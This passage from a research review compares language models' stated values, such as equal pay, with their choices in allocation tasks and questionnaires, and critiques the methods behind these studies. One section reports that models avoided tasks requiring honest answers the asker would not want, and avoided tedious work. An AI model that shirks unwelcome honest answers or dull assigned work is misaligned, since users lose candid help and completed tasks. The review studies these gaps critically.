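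Some models may also look much more egalitarian in EconEvals than when they divide goods because they tend to split money evenly. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, two people both value one good at 60 and another at 40, and the planner also has 50 in money. Giving 15 to the person with the better good and 35 to the other leaves both with 75. Claude, Llama and Gemini instead split the money evenly, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65. The same habit would look egalitarian in EconEvals, where workers receive only money. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o didn't have the habit and still equalised pay more strictly than Claude or Gemini did.

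## Questionnaire studies that set stated values beside choices

Most of the experiments with jobs and goods record a model's choices but not its stated values. Three questionnaire studies record both for the same model. Few of their questions concern work, and none of the studies has a model draw up a schedule for people like Ana and Ben.

### One value, from rating to action

Shen and colleagues built ValueActionLens on 56 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including equality, wealth, loyalty and social power. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, to get 132 scenarios, then paired every value with every scenario, which made 7,392 pairings. For each pairing, a language model wrote two short first-person actions, one for somebody who holds the value and one for somebody who rejects it.

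One example from the questionnaire is social power, defined as control over others and dominance, in the scenario of work in India. The prompt tells the model to suppose it is from India and asks how strongly it agrees with the value at work. The model answers eight versions of this question, and Shen and colleagues average the ratings. Separately, the model chooses between the two actions, again in eight versions. In the example they print, the model disagrees with social power but chooses to make decisions for the team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a mismatch and warn that such a model might carry out critical tasks without human oversight.

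Choosing to delegate and set deadlines is weak evidence that a model favors dominance. Both are ordinary parts of running a team, and a manager who dislikes dominance can do them. If the alternative was to leave the team without a plan, the model may simply have preferred competent management.

It is also unclear whose values the ratings describe, since a model answering as if it were from India may be guessing what people in India think. GPT-4o-mini's ratings and choices matched better for the United States (an alignment rate of 0.67) than for the Philippines (0.47), and several other models also did worse on African and Asian countries. The models may hold less consistent values when answering for these countries, or they may be worse at guessing what people there think.

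### How often statements and choices disagree

The table shows both kinds of mismatch for the seven models. The alignment rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are averages across the 12 countries.

| Model | Endorses the value, picks the action against it | Rejects the value, picks the action for it | Mismatches as a share of all pairings | Alignment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% | 0.56 |
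| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% | 0.18 |

In almost all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches, it rejected a value and then chose the action that favoured it. Its alignment rate and mismatches together imply that it chose the action favouring the value about 97% of the time overall, and about 90% of the time when it had rejected the value. It seems to have chosen that action almost regardless of the value. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, endorsing values and then choosing against them.

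The alignment rate exaggerates the difference between the models because it counts only shared rejections. A rough calculation based on shared endorsements gives 0.89 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini.

The share of mismatches can also make a model look more consistent than it is. A model that rejected a fifth of the values and then always picked the affirming action would have a mismatch rate of only 20%, even though its choices would not depend on its ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo comes close to this pattern. GPT-4o-mini has a similar mismatch rate, 15.5%, but its ratings do help to predict its choices, though far from perfectly. If its choices had been unrelated to its ratings, and it had still rejected values as often as it did in each test, about 29% of the pairings would have been mismatches.

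Gu and colleagues used far fewer questions, 23 general and 124 concrete, and tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives each model's absolute deviations, which are the sizes of the differences between how often it favours a principle in general questions and how often it does so in concrete ones.

| Kind of preference | General questions | Concrete questions | Average deviation, GPT-4.1 | Average deviation, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
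| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equality and fairness | 5 | 23 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Moral dilemmas | 4 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 6 | 39 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 4 | 23 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Miscellaneous, such as cooperation and the environment | 4 | 15 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

GPT-4.1 shifted most on reciprocity, which concerns how people return good or bad treatment, and Gemini shifted most on the miscellaneous questions. Gu and colleagues also report a divergence measure, which is highest for the same categories, but its size depends partly on an arbitrary constant. They add 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a complete reversal scores 3 instead of infinity. One reciprocity question reached that score, but it would have scored 2 if the constant had been 0.01.

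Some of these shifts aren't contradictions. In the car scenario, GPT-4.1 swerved into one person to save five, as its general answer implied, but refused to swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation from the principle of saving the most lives. But the general question was only about sacrificing one person, and someone could consistently accept sacrificing one person and refuse to sacrifice two.

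Other general questions are about human behaviour rather than the model's own principles. Before playing Peter and Kate, for instance, GPT-4.1 was asked whether people put attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. It said yes, but a model could believe this about people and still make the opposite choice for itself.

### Results on fairness and equality

The average deviation was smallest for equality and fairness in both of the models that Gu and colleagues compared. This is weak evidence that stated views about fairness predict choices better than stated views about risk or reciprocity. Gemini's figure for risk is almost the same as its figure for fairness, and each general question on fairness has only about five concrete versions, so one changed answer moves the deviation by about 0.2, as much as GPT-4.1's average for the whole category.

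The categories also overlap. Gu and colleagues describe reciprocity partly as valuing fair treatment and list workplace incentives among its applications, so a manager rewarding a loyal worker with the better job could count as either reciprocity or fairness. GPT-4.1 looks steady on fairness in the table partly because the questions on which it shifted most are in another category.

ValueActionLens defines equality as equal opportunity for all, and several different schedules for Ana and Ben meet that definition. A model's rating of equality therefore can't be checked against the pay gap.

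Shen and colleagues discuss being independent, choosing one's own goals and being moderate as examples of values with large gaps in GPT-4o-mini, but equality is not among their examples. The model's alignment rate was also close to its overall rate of 0.56 on the topics closest to allocation, at 0.55 in scenarios about inequality and 0.57 in those about work.

To analyse harm, one of the researchers read just over 7,100 mismatches and classified those that pointed to a possible risk. Discrimination, meaning unequal treatment by characteristics such as race or gender, accounted for 334 of the 480 risks recorded. About one mismatch in 20 therefore raised a concern about discrimination, in that one person's judgement. The researcher inferred these risks from the chosen sentences, and they did not involve actual losses of jobs or wages.

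### People have the gap too

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people the same tests as models to find out whether people have the same mismatch between stated values and choices. Without that comparison, a mismatch in a model might look like a flaw in how companies build models.

The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, with 600 in each of five areas, including career and work. Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, each wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten broad values, such as benevolence, achievement, power and tradition. This gave 20 actions per request, which the researchers split into five questions with four options each. They gave the questions to ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones.

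A standard questionnaire measured the stated values. It describes 40 people in a sentence or two each and asks how similar the respondent is to each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. The study also enrolled 55 people born in the United States, of whom 47 passed the attention checks. Each completed the same questionnaire and answered up to 110 of the advice questions.

Each person and each model has two profiles of ten numbers. One shows how strongly they say they hold each value, and the other how often they pick the action written for it.

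| Comparison | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Choices of one model and another | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Choices of one person and another | −0.79 to 0.98 |
| Average choices of people and of models | 0.99 |
| Average stated values of people and of models | 0.91 |
| Stated values and choices, people | 0.41 |
| Stated values and choices, models | 0.32 |

On these figures, stated values are a poor guide to choices in people as well as models. The difference between the correlations, 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, means little because each rests on only ten values. If we treat those values as a random sample, the margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 0.8 for people and from −0.4 to 0.8 for models, so either figure is consistent with no correlation or a strong one.

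The two figures are also nearly the same finding, because on average the people and the models gave almost the same self-descriptions and made almost the same choices. Any gap between statements and choices in one group should therefore appear in the other. People and models may share a real inconsistency, but the two tests might also disagree for a reason unrelated to the respondents, such as the wording of the options.

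The people also only answered questions, and none of them had a child, a job or a debt at stake in the scenarios they read. The 0.41 figure compares what they said about themselves with what they said they would do, so it doesn't measure how far they live by their values. The study gives a human baseline for inconsistency between two questionnaires, and it would be wrong to use it to excuse a model whose schedules contradict its stated preference.

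The nearly perfect agreement between models may also overstate their similarity, because the correlations compare totals rather than individual answers. If two models each pick the benevolent action in 15% of the questions, that part of their profiles matches even if they never pick it in the same question. In EconEvals, which measures one specific conflict, litmus scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.69, so models with similar overall values could still run a workplace very differently.

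The models agreed with one another more than people did partly because they gave more answers. Most models answered all 15,000 questions, and the researchers averaged the results over five wordings. A person answered roughly a hundred, and each value was an option in only about 43 of those. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time. With so few answers and so much inconsistency, even people with identical values would get somewhat different profiles. Correlating a random hundred answers from each model would be a fairer comparison. The models would probably still agree more than people do, but by a smaller margin.

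### Whether the actions express the values

All of the results on ValueActionLens assume that an action written to show a value does show it. Shen and colleagues had 27 people from nine of the countries check 90 of the 14,784 actions, ten for each country. These reviewers judged that 88% of the actions accurately reflected agreement or disagreement with the value. The figure was 100% for Germany and the United States and 70% for Egypt.

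Each choice involves two actions, so if 12% of actions are faulty and the faults are independent, about 23% of the choices contain at least one faulty option. That is more than the share of mismatches for any of the seven models. Faulty actions could therefore have caused many of the mismatches, although a model can still pick the option that fits its rating when an action is faulty. Having people check the actions in the mismatched cases, and in a similar number of matched ones, would show whether faults are more common where statements and choices disagree.

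Two of the printed examples suggest that they might be. One is the manager in India who delegates and sets deadlines. In the other, about religion in the United States, a model endorses loyalty, defined as being faithful to one's friends and group, and then picks an action in which a person publicly criticises members of their religious group when they disagree. The accompanying explanation describes this as resistance to blind allegiance. Most people who value loyalty don't think it requires them to stay silent about everything their friends do.

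To test their options, Huang and colleagues instead named a value and asked two experts to pick the action that fitted it, for 50 questions with four options each. The experts were right 91.3% of the time, and four models given the same task on all 15,000 questions averaged 88.7%. Occasional mislabelling can't explain the weak correlations in this study, because errors, if spread evenly over the values, would flatten every profile but leave the order of the values much the same.

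A more serious difficulty is that someone may pick an action without holding the value it is meant to express. The check shows only that someone looking for a value can find the matching action. In the question that Huang and colleagues print, a parent complains that their former partner plans to take their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle, without consulting them. The options are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about the agreement they made, to focus on the child's enjoyment, or to remind the former partner of family traditions. I expect most people would propose the meeting, whether they care most about security, kindness or tradition, because it is the most sensible advice.

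If many questions are like this, the models agree with one another partly because they recognise good advice, and their choices correlate weakly with their stated values because those values had little influence on the answer. Researchers could check this by having people rate how sensible each option is, without telling them which value it represents, and then testing whether stated values still predict choices between about equally sensible options.

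In another experiment in the same study, four models had to either select the action that best fitted a named value or answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Accuracy was up to 6.6 percentage points lower in the second version, with the largest drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the value of achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance, but a realistic portrayal would produce some drop. A person who cares a great deal about achievement doesn't treat every family dispute as a chance to achieve something, so a sensible answer can easily look like a failure to act on the value.

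### Choosing an action and taking it

Wang and colleagues objected to the car scenario because choosing a described action is still answering a question, and that objection holds even if the options are perfectly written. A model that picks the sentence about delegating tasks has not delegated any, so a mismatch between that choice and its rating of the value shows only that two of its answers disagree.

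Huang and colleagues use requests for advice, and giving advice is a large part of what chat models do for their users. A model's recommendation of a meeting is therefore closer to its real behaviour than a person's statement that "I would propose a meeting" is to theirs. But the study gives the model four options, which a user asking for advice doesn't do. With a real user, the model has to think of the meeting itself and decide how much to say about the child and about the broken agreement.

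*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* compared models' multiple-choice answers with their free replies to simulated users in situations where two values conflict. In the free replies, models gave less priority to protective values, such as harmlessness, and more to personal ones, such as the user's autonomy. A questionnaire could therefore show that a model's choices match its stated concern for safety when its replies to users would not, or show a gap that is absent from those replies.

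Gaps between stated values and actions also appear when the action is a written reply. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports an alignment rate of 0.45 between GPT-4o's stated values and its replies. A written reply is a fairer test of a chatbot than a choice between two sentences, but for a model that assigns work, the relevant action is how it assigns that work.

Choosing a schedule also differs from choosing a described action because a schedule can mean giving up output. Huang and colleagues told the models that wrote their options to describe only the action and to leave out things like its benefits. An option written that way for Ana and Ben might be "Give both workers the large job equally often", with no mention of the 20 units of output this would lose over ten days. A model whose stated values include equality could pick this option every time and then never swap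 the workers' jobs once it was given the output figures.

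## How question format and real consequences change the measured gap

A model with no preference between equal pay and total output can still appear to have a value-action gap if it has to choose one. Suppose the model managing Ana and Ben is indifferent and always picks the first option. The general question lists equal pay first, so the model seems to prioritize equality. When it chooses between schedules, the one with no swaps is listed first, so it seems to prioritize efficiency. A researcher would record a complete reversal caused entirely by the order of the options.

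### Letting models decline to choose

Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models to see how much the measured gap depends on forced choice. Their 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, come from principles Anthropic and OpenAI published for their models. Pairing the values in both orders and five wordings gives 1,200 general questions about which value should take priority. The models also face dilemmas, each of which describes a situation, such as monitoring a clinical trial, and offers two actions. Picking an action counts as a win for every value that supports it and a loss for every value that supports the other action.

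The researchers then added two neutral answers, one for equal preference and one for "it depends" or "cannot decide". They left neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Neutral answers allowed in | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither test | varies widely between models | about 0.2 |
| general questions only | substantially higher | about 0.7 |
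| both tests | near zero or negative for many models | – |

Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers to the general questions were neutral. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly chose an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers almost every time.

Neutral answers can raise the correlation without any change in behaviour. Suppose a model puts honesty above equality, efficiency and creativity, and is indifferent among those three. When it has to choose, it happens to rank them equality, efficiency, creativity in the general questions and creativity, efficiency, equality in the dilemmas. The correlation between the two full rankings is 0.2, although the model's one real preference is the same in both. If the model can say in the general questions that the three matter equally, they tie in the stated ranking, and its correlation with the same dilemma ranking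 rises to 0.77.

When models can also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the revealed ranking depends on the few answers in which they choose a side. A correlation near zero then mostly reflects too little information to rank the values, so it is not evidence that the models contradict themselves.

The original gap may still be real despite the higher correlations. Dropping the comparisons on which a model is undecided leaves the ones where it has a strong view, and agreement should be higher there. The higher correlations are therefore weak evidence about close calls, which may include the choice between equal pay and output. Mahajan and colleagues also found that more capable models had higher correlations when only the general questions allowed neutral answers (0.58 across 16 models, p = 0.02). The link did not appear under the other two procedures, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

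For work allocation, it makes sense to allow neutral answers in the question but not in the task. "No general view" can be an honest answer to a question about equal pay, but the model acting as manager still has to assign jobs to Ana and Ben, and any schedule it submits will favour one goal to some degree.

A manager who answers "it depends" may still have a definite preference, such as accepting a loss of 5 units for equal pay but refusing to lose 20. A general question can't capture that preference, and counting the answer as neutral wrongly treats the manager as indifferent.

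Another approach is to let the model abstain and estimate the penalty it assigns to abstaining. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) let models diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or defer the decision. From each model's choices and its estimates of the probability of illness, they calculated the penalty it implicitly assigned to deferring relative to a false alarm. Ana and Ben's manager could similarly be allowed to pass the schedule to a human supervisor, with a stated loss of output. The amount of output it would give up to avoid deciding would show how difficult it finds the conflict.

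### Giving a model its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues found that reminding models of their own stated rankings in the system prompt didn't reliably help. The prompt told the model to follow the 16 values in strict order. For each dilemma, the model had to find the highest-ranked value behind each action, then choose the action whose value ranked higher.

A few small models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly, while the Claude models consistently got worse.

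The ranking in the prompt may not have fairly summarized the model's answers. The researchers derived it from the general questions that allowed neutral answers, after removing the neutral ones. If a model was neutral 90% of the time, its ranking was based on about one answer for each of the 120 pairs. The prompt still gave a strict order, even though such a model had mostly answered "it depends". A dilemma can also involve several values on each side, so even if a model followed its ranking perfectly, its choices wouldn't reproduce the ranking exactly.

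Prompts also seem to help less when there are more values to rank. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, similar prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A manager choosing between equality and efficiency has only two values to rank, so a prompt might work better there.

### Option order and wording

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used a standard forced-choice template, in which the model may answer only "A" or "B". To control for order effects, it asked each question in both orders and added up the answers. This removes the false reversal in the opening example, because a manager that always picks the first option would choose each goal 50% of the time.

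Adding up the answers from both orders can hide real preferences, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work tasks by odds of about 257 to 1. Suppose a model with that bias also prefers equal pay by 3 to 1. It would pick equal pay 99.9% of the time when that option comes first and 1.2% of the time when it comes second. The average is 50.5%, which looks like almost no preference. Wang and colleagues avoided this by estimating the position bias separately and removing it from the scores, which works as long as the model occasionally picks the second option.

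The bias can vary between tests of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by about 5 to 1 when choosing between questions to answer, but the first by about 3 to 1 when choosing between work tasks. A correction from one test therefore can't be applied to another. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases on average.

The order of answer options can change a study's conclusion as well as its scores. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on different mixtures of opinions changed models' agreement with those opinions. In most cases, reversing the answer options reversed the direction of the measured change. Order mattered much less in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, where reversing the rating scales moved the average score by only 0.03. But that figure is an average over models, so biases in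 opposite directions would partly cancel out.

Wording matters especially for questions about sharing. Social value orientation measures how much weight someone gives another person's payoff when dividing money with them. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) compared two types of prompt and found that GPT-5.4 was self-interested under one and prosocial under the other. The result seems to depend on whether the model is choosing for itself or predicting what others would choose.

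Huang and colleagues tested five differently worded versions of each prompt and found that stated values varied by 9.3% of their average, while choices in concrete scenarios varied by 2.5%. When a model's stated value and its choice disagree, the stated value may therefore be the less stable of the two, at least in that study.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most of the tests above ask only for an answer, which has no consequences for the model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 20 models from 10 providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. Each model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then had to start work. Economists use a similar design with people, who are more likely to reveal what they want if they will actually get it.

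In one experiment, models chose between two lists of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting up to 160 temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks involved the same amount of text, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter list for the tedious ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

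Another experiment offered models pairs of questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but a language model wrote some to match the contemplative essays that models mostly produce when they are free to write about anything. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the other categories. The models also avoided requests for ethical judgements or product recommendations, and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

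In the third experiment, models chose between professional tasks from nine industries. They tended to pick scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. They agreed with each other less on these choices (median correlation 0.53) than on the questions (0.79).

Wang and colleagues didn't collect stated preferences separately, so their results can't show a value-action gap. They also didn't ask the models to make the same choices hypothetically, which would have shown whether having to do the work makes a difference. They could easily add this by presenting the same pairs in the same words and telling the model that it won't have to do either task. Their design also had no neutral answer, so a model with no preference between two tasks still had to pick one.

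Doing work may not burden a model the way spending money burdens a person. The researchers measured effort by the length of the output, and acknowledge that exertion might be more complex than that. They also stopped the professional tasks after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), although the models couldn't have known they would.

These preferences are about the model's own tasks, so we can't infer from them how it treats other people. A model that avoids sorting long lists might give all the sorting to Ben, share it equally or rotate it. Such preferences could still distort a test of fairness. Rotating jobs among four workers for 30 days takes more planning than giving the largest job to the fastest worker every day. A model that dislikes tedium might choose the second schedule because it is easier to write, and an observer would mistake this for a preference for efficiency.

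### Whether consequences in a prompt count

A researcher can tell a model that its decision has consequences, but the model usually can't check whether that's true. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with detailed decisions, such as whether to plant an experimental crop, and takes no position on whether models treat any of them as real.

Describing consequences has a moderate effect on decisions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same choice in 88% of 98 moral dilemmas whether or not the prompt spelled out the consequences.

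Models don't seem to work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes for seven models by having each model choose between pairs. The models then wrote essays and other texts for a competition. If a text won, the competition's sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

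Preferences predict later behaviour much better when the later task is also a choice between outcomes. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank organisations and other entities, then asked them in separate queries which one a user should donate to. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with this advice, and at 0.80 to 0.91 with how the models divided $100,000. The preferences had little or no effect on the accuracy of the models' work. Scheduling work for Ana and Ben is a choice between outcomes, so this evidence suggests that a well-measured preference for equal pay should predict the schedule fairly well.

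The result changes when the model has a stake of its own. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared 15 sets of single choices with play in three games where the model and a partner could contribute to, or draw on, something they shared. They described each model's preferences by this formula, leaving aside a constant that only sets the scale:

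value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × payoff gap + v × environmental benefit

In the single choices, *a* was about 0.5 for all three models, so they weighted the partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, *a* was close to zero. The weight on equality, *e*, was close to zero in both settings.

Nobody received any money in either setting, so real consequences can't explain the shift. Unlike the other setting, the games had several rounds and a partner who also acted. The prompt also disclosed the fixed rule the partner followed, which may have made the partner look like a program with no use for money.

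The models could pursue equality when told to. When they were instructed to care only about narrowing the payoff gap, their estimated *e* in the games averaged 0.98 out of 1. They gave equality almost no weight until they were told to pursue it. This fits the suspicion that the wording of the EconEvals prompt caused much of the equal pay there.

### A sound test for Ana and Ben's manager

Suppose the model acting as manager is asked to choose between producing 120 units, with the workers paid $800 and $400, and producing 100 units, with each paid $600. It should also be able to answer "equally good" or "I would need to know more". If it says it would need to know more, a follow-up should ask what. When the model draws up the schedule, it should have to commit to one of the two options.

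Each task needs several wordings and both option orders, with Ana listed first in half the schedules and Ben first in the other half. The researcher should report how often answers change with the order, because an even split could come from a model that is indifferent or one that always picks the first option.

Repeated runs are useful only if something varies between them. Mahajan and colleagues set their models to give the same answer every time and took the stability of the rankings as a sign of genuine tendencies, but a model with no preference that always picks the first option would also be stable. Asking an identical question ten times at that setting gives only one observation. Sampling answers to different wordings of the question would show how firm the preference is. The schedules need repeating as well, since EconEvals found that one model's runs could end near either extreme.

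To make the choice binding, the researcher could hire two people to do the jobs, pay them according to the schedule and tell the model so. Paying out one schedule in 20, chosen at random, would keep the cost down. A second group of runs would use the same numbers with imaginary workers. Comparing the groups would show whether being told that the workers are real changes the allocation, although the model could not verify that they are.

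Random variation in a model's choices can produce some of the remaining mismatch. Suppose a model prefers equal pay but picks the other option 10% of the time, at random, in both tests. A statement would then disagree with a schedule 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even with no value-action gap. Two statements by the same model would disagree just as often, so the researcher should measure that rate first and count only the mismatch above it.

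## Why statements and allocations diverge, and attempts to close the gap

If a careful test still shows that Ana and Ben's manager endorses equal pay but never swaps the jobs, there are at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same model.

| Explanation | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| The model has no stable preference | Its answers stay the same across wordings, its schedules stay the same across runs, and the two still conflict |
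| Training shaped its statements more than its choices | Training it to state a different preference changes its schedules just as much |
| The concrete case contains relevant facts that the general question left out | The conflict remains when the question includes those facts |
| The model can't work out the schedule it intends | It produces that schedule when told to |
| The model uses "fair" in different senses | The conflict remains when the question and the task name the same standard |

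### Unstable preferences

If a model has no preference about how work is divided, its statement and its schedule both depend on how the prompt happens to be worded, so they can't contradict each other. This describes base models fairly well, since they have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions.

In *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired 1,225 direct questions with practical ones. For example, they asked a model whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, then had it plan activities for a summer camp. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave matching answers to 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. It assigned the options almost equal probabilities in both questions, so a small shift was often enough to change its answer.

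Trained models gave much firmer answers but still contradicted themselves. GPT-4 Turbo, the most consistent of the 12 models, gave matching answers on 76% of the pairs. When Xu and colleagues reworded a sample of the questions five times, the models mostly gave the same answers, so unstable answers can't explain all of the mismatch.

It isn't a good explanation of most allocations in EconEvals either. GPT-4.1's average litmus score was 0.00, and since no run can score below 0, every run must have ended near 0. But a model that allocates this consistently can still have an unstable stated preference. Stable choices are also compatible with the other four explanations.

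### Training on statements and training on choices

Companies train chat models partly by rewarding replies that people approve of. Those replies presumably include many remarks about fairness and very few 30-day work schedules. A model could therefore learn to endorse equal pay without learning to assign jobs accordingly.

Xu and colleagues trained several small models to reverse their answers to either the direct questions or the practical ones, then checked whether their answers to the other kind changed too. The trained answers changed far more often than the others, and a substantial share of the others moved in the wrong direction. Adding four new practical situations for each item helped more than adding paraphrases. For Mistral 7B Instruct, 71% of answers matched without either addition, 74% with paraphrases and 86% with new situations.

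This is the most direct evidence for the training explanation, but the models date from 2023 and may have generalized poorly from any training. A useful control would be to train a model on one wording of an opinion and test it on another. If the opinion transferred poorly between wordings too, the problem wouldn't be specific to statements and actions.

Xu and colleagues also claim that ordinary training makes the inconsistency worse, but their data don't really support this. After training, the share of matching answers rose in three of five base models and fell in two. The similarity between the probabilities fell in all five, but it tends to fall when a model becomes more confident and still gives some mismatched answers.

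If training mainly taught models to say approved things, their statements should usually look better than their choices when the two differ. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) tested 24 models and found a "virtue signaling gap" in 75% of them, which means they rated themselves as more altruistic than their choices were. This is consistent with that explanation, although self-ratings and rates of altruistic choices are not on the same scale. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) argues more generally that current training methods "shape outputs rather than dispositions". But a schedule written by a model is also an output, so this argument doesn't explain why training would change models' statements but not their schedules.

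In EconEvals, nearly all the models gave up a lot of revenue for equal pay. That result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of this explanation, in which models say they value equality but prioritize efficiency when they act. However, the prompt had named equal pay as a goal.

### Facts missing from the general question

A manager who endorses equal pay may reasonably reconsider on learning that it reduces output by 20 units. Xu and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by making each pair of questions depend on a single principle, but one of their examples shows how difficult that is. The general statement is that all children should have to complete their education before they start work. The model then plays a careers counsellor advising a student who is struggling to finish high school. Steering the student towards skills training counts as inconsistent, although the student's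 difficulties are a good reason to make an exception.

The experiment by Collins and colleagues also fits this explanation. Models gave employees' enjoyment much less weight when the stakes were high, and a general question about enjoyment doesn't mention the stakes. If Ana and Ben's manager saw the output and pay figures, chose equal pay, and still never swapped, missing facts about cost couldn't explain the conflict.

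### Skill and the meaning of "fair"

Inability to achieve the goal is the easiest explanation to test, because a researcher can tell the model to pursue it. Inability explains much of GPT-4o's behaviour when dividing goods, since GPT-4o rarely produced an equal division even when told to, but usually picked one from a menu. It explains much less in EconEvals, where nearly all the models did well at each goal separately.

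Differences in the meaning of "fair" are harder to detect. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three of the models that played pirates. When the pirate saw only their own pile, the reasoning of all three models was mainly about whether it was a proportional share. When the pirate saw every pile, the reasoning was about proportionality or envy if the question was whether the share was acceptable, and about what the pirate stood to gain if the question was whether to swap. The exception was envy-free divisions, where the reasoning was about envy for both questions.

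A model could likewise apply one standard when it approves a schedule and another when it draws one up. This looks a lot like having no stable preference, but the two can be told apart. If the model reliably takes "fair" to mean equal pay in one question and reward by contribution in another, its statement and schedule should match once the standard is named. If it has no stable preference, its answers should still vary with irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options.

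### Whether reasoning closes the gap

Having a model think before it acts seems an obvious remedy. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, by Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, tests it with a framework called VALDI. The framework contains 4,941 requests for advice, which GPT-4o produced by rephrasing 1,194 existing scenarios without naming any values. Each request comes with three tasks:

- The model rates each of Schwartz's ten broad values as one to encourage, treat neutrally or discourage when advising this user.
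- It replies to the user immediately.
- It writes out four steps of reasoning and then replies.

Two OpenAI models then identify the values in the text and label the reply's stance on each. Their labels agreed substantially with those of human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The alignment rate is the F1 score between these labels and the model's ratings, averaged over the three possible labels. The table gives the rates for 500 of the requests.

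| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the alignment rate in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", the appearance of principled reasoning without matching behaviour.

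Missing facts can't explain the gap here, because the model sees the user's request when it rates the values. Much of the gap comes from omission rather than contradiction. By a rough calculation from the published counts, GPT-4o took a side on about 4.7 of the ten values per request when it rated them, but its replies after reasoning expressed only about 2.0, so at least 2.7 went unexpressed. Rakshit and colleagues also report a distance measure that counts an omission as 1 and a reversal as 2. The total averaged about 3.6, so omissions make up at least three quarters of it.

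A short reply about a job offer doesn't have room for every value the model rates as worth encouraging, and leaving one out isn't the same as acting against it. A schedule can't leave out pay in this way, because any division of the work affects what people earn.

GPT-4o dropped some values far more often than others. When power or stimulation (the desire for novelty) came up in its reasoning, the reply omitted it 83% of the time, compared with 32% for security. Universalism, the value closest to fairness, was omitted about half the time. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training for socially acceptable replies filters out the more self-centred values. That would support the training explanation, but the model may also have covered many considerations in its reasoning and kept only the useful ones in its reply.

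The rating task has no reasoning step, which complicates the comparison further. If reasoning improved the advice, it could also widen the gap between the advice and a rating given without reasoning. Having the model reason before both tasks would be a fairer test.

Other studies found mixed results from having models reason before they choose. When Xu and colleagues had models explain the belief behind a choice before making it, GPT-4's share of matching answers rose from 76% to 79%, but the share for ChatGLM3 6B, a small model, fell from 54% to 48%. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, forcing models to answer briefly usually made their allocations less equal. Reasoning may help more with allocation than with advice, because making an equal schedule takes some calculation.

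### Repairing the reply instead of the reasoning

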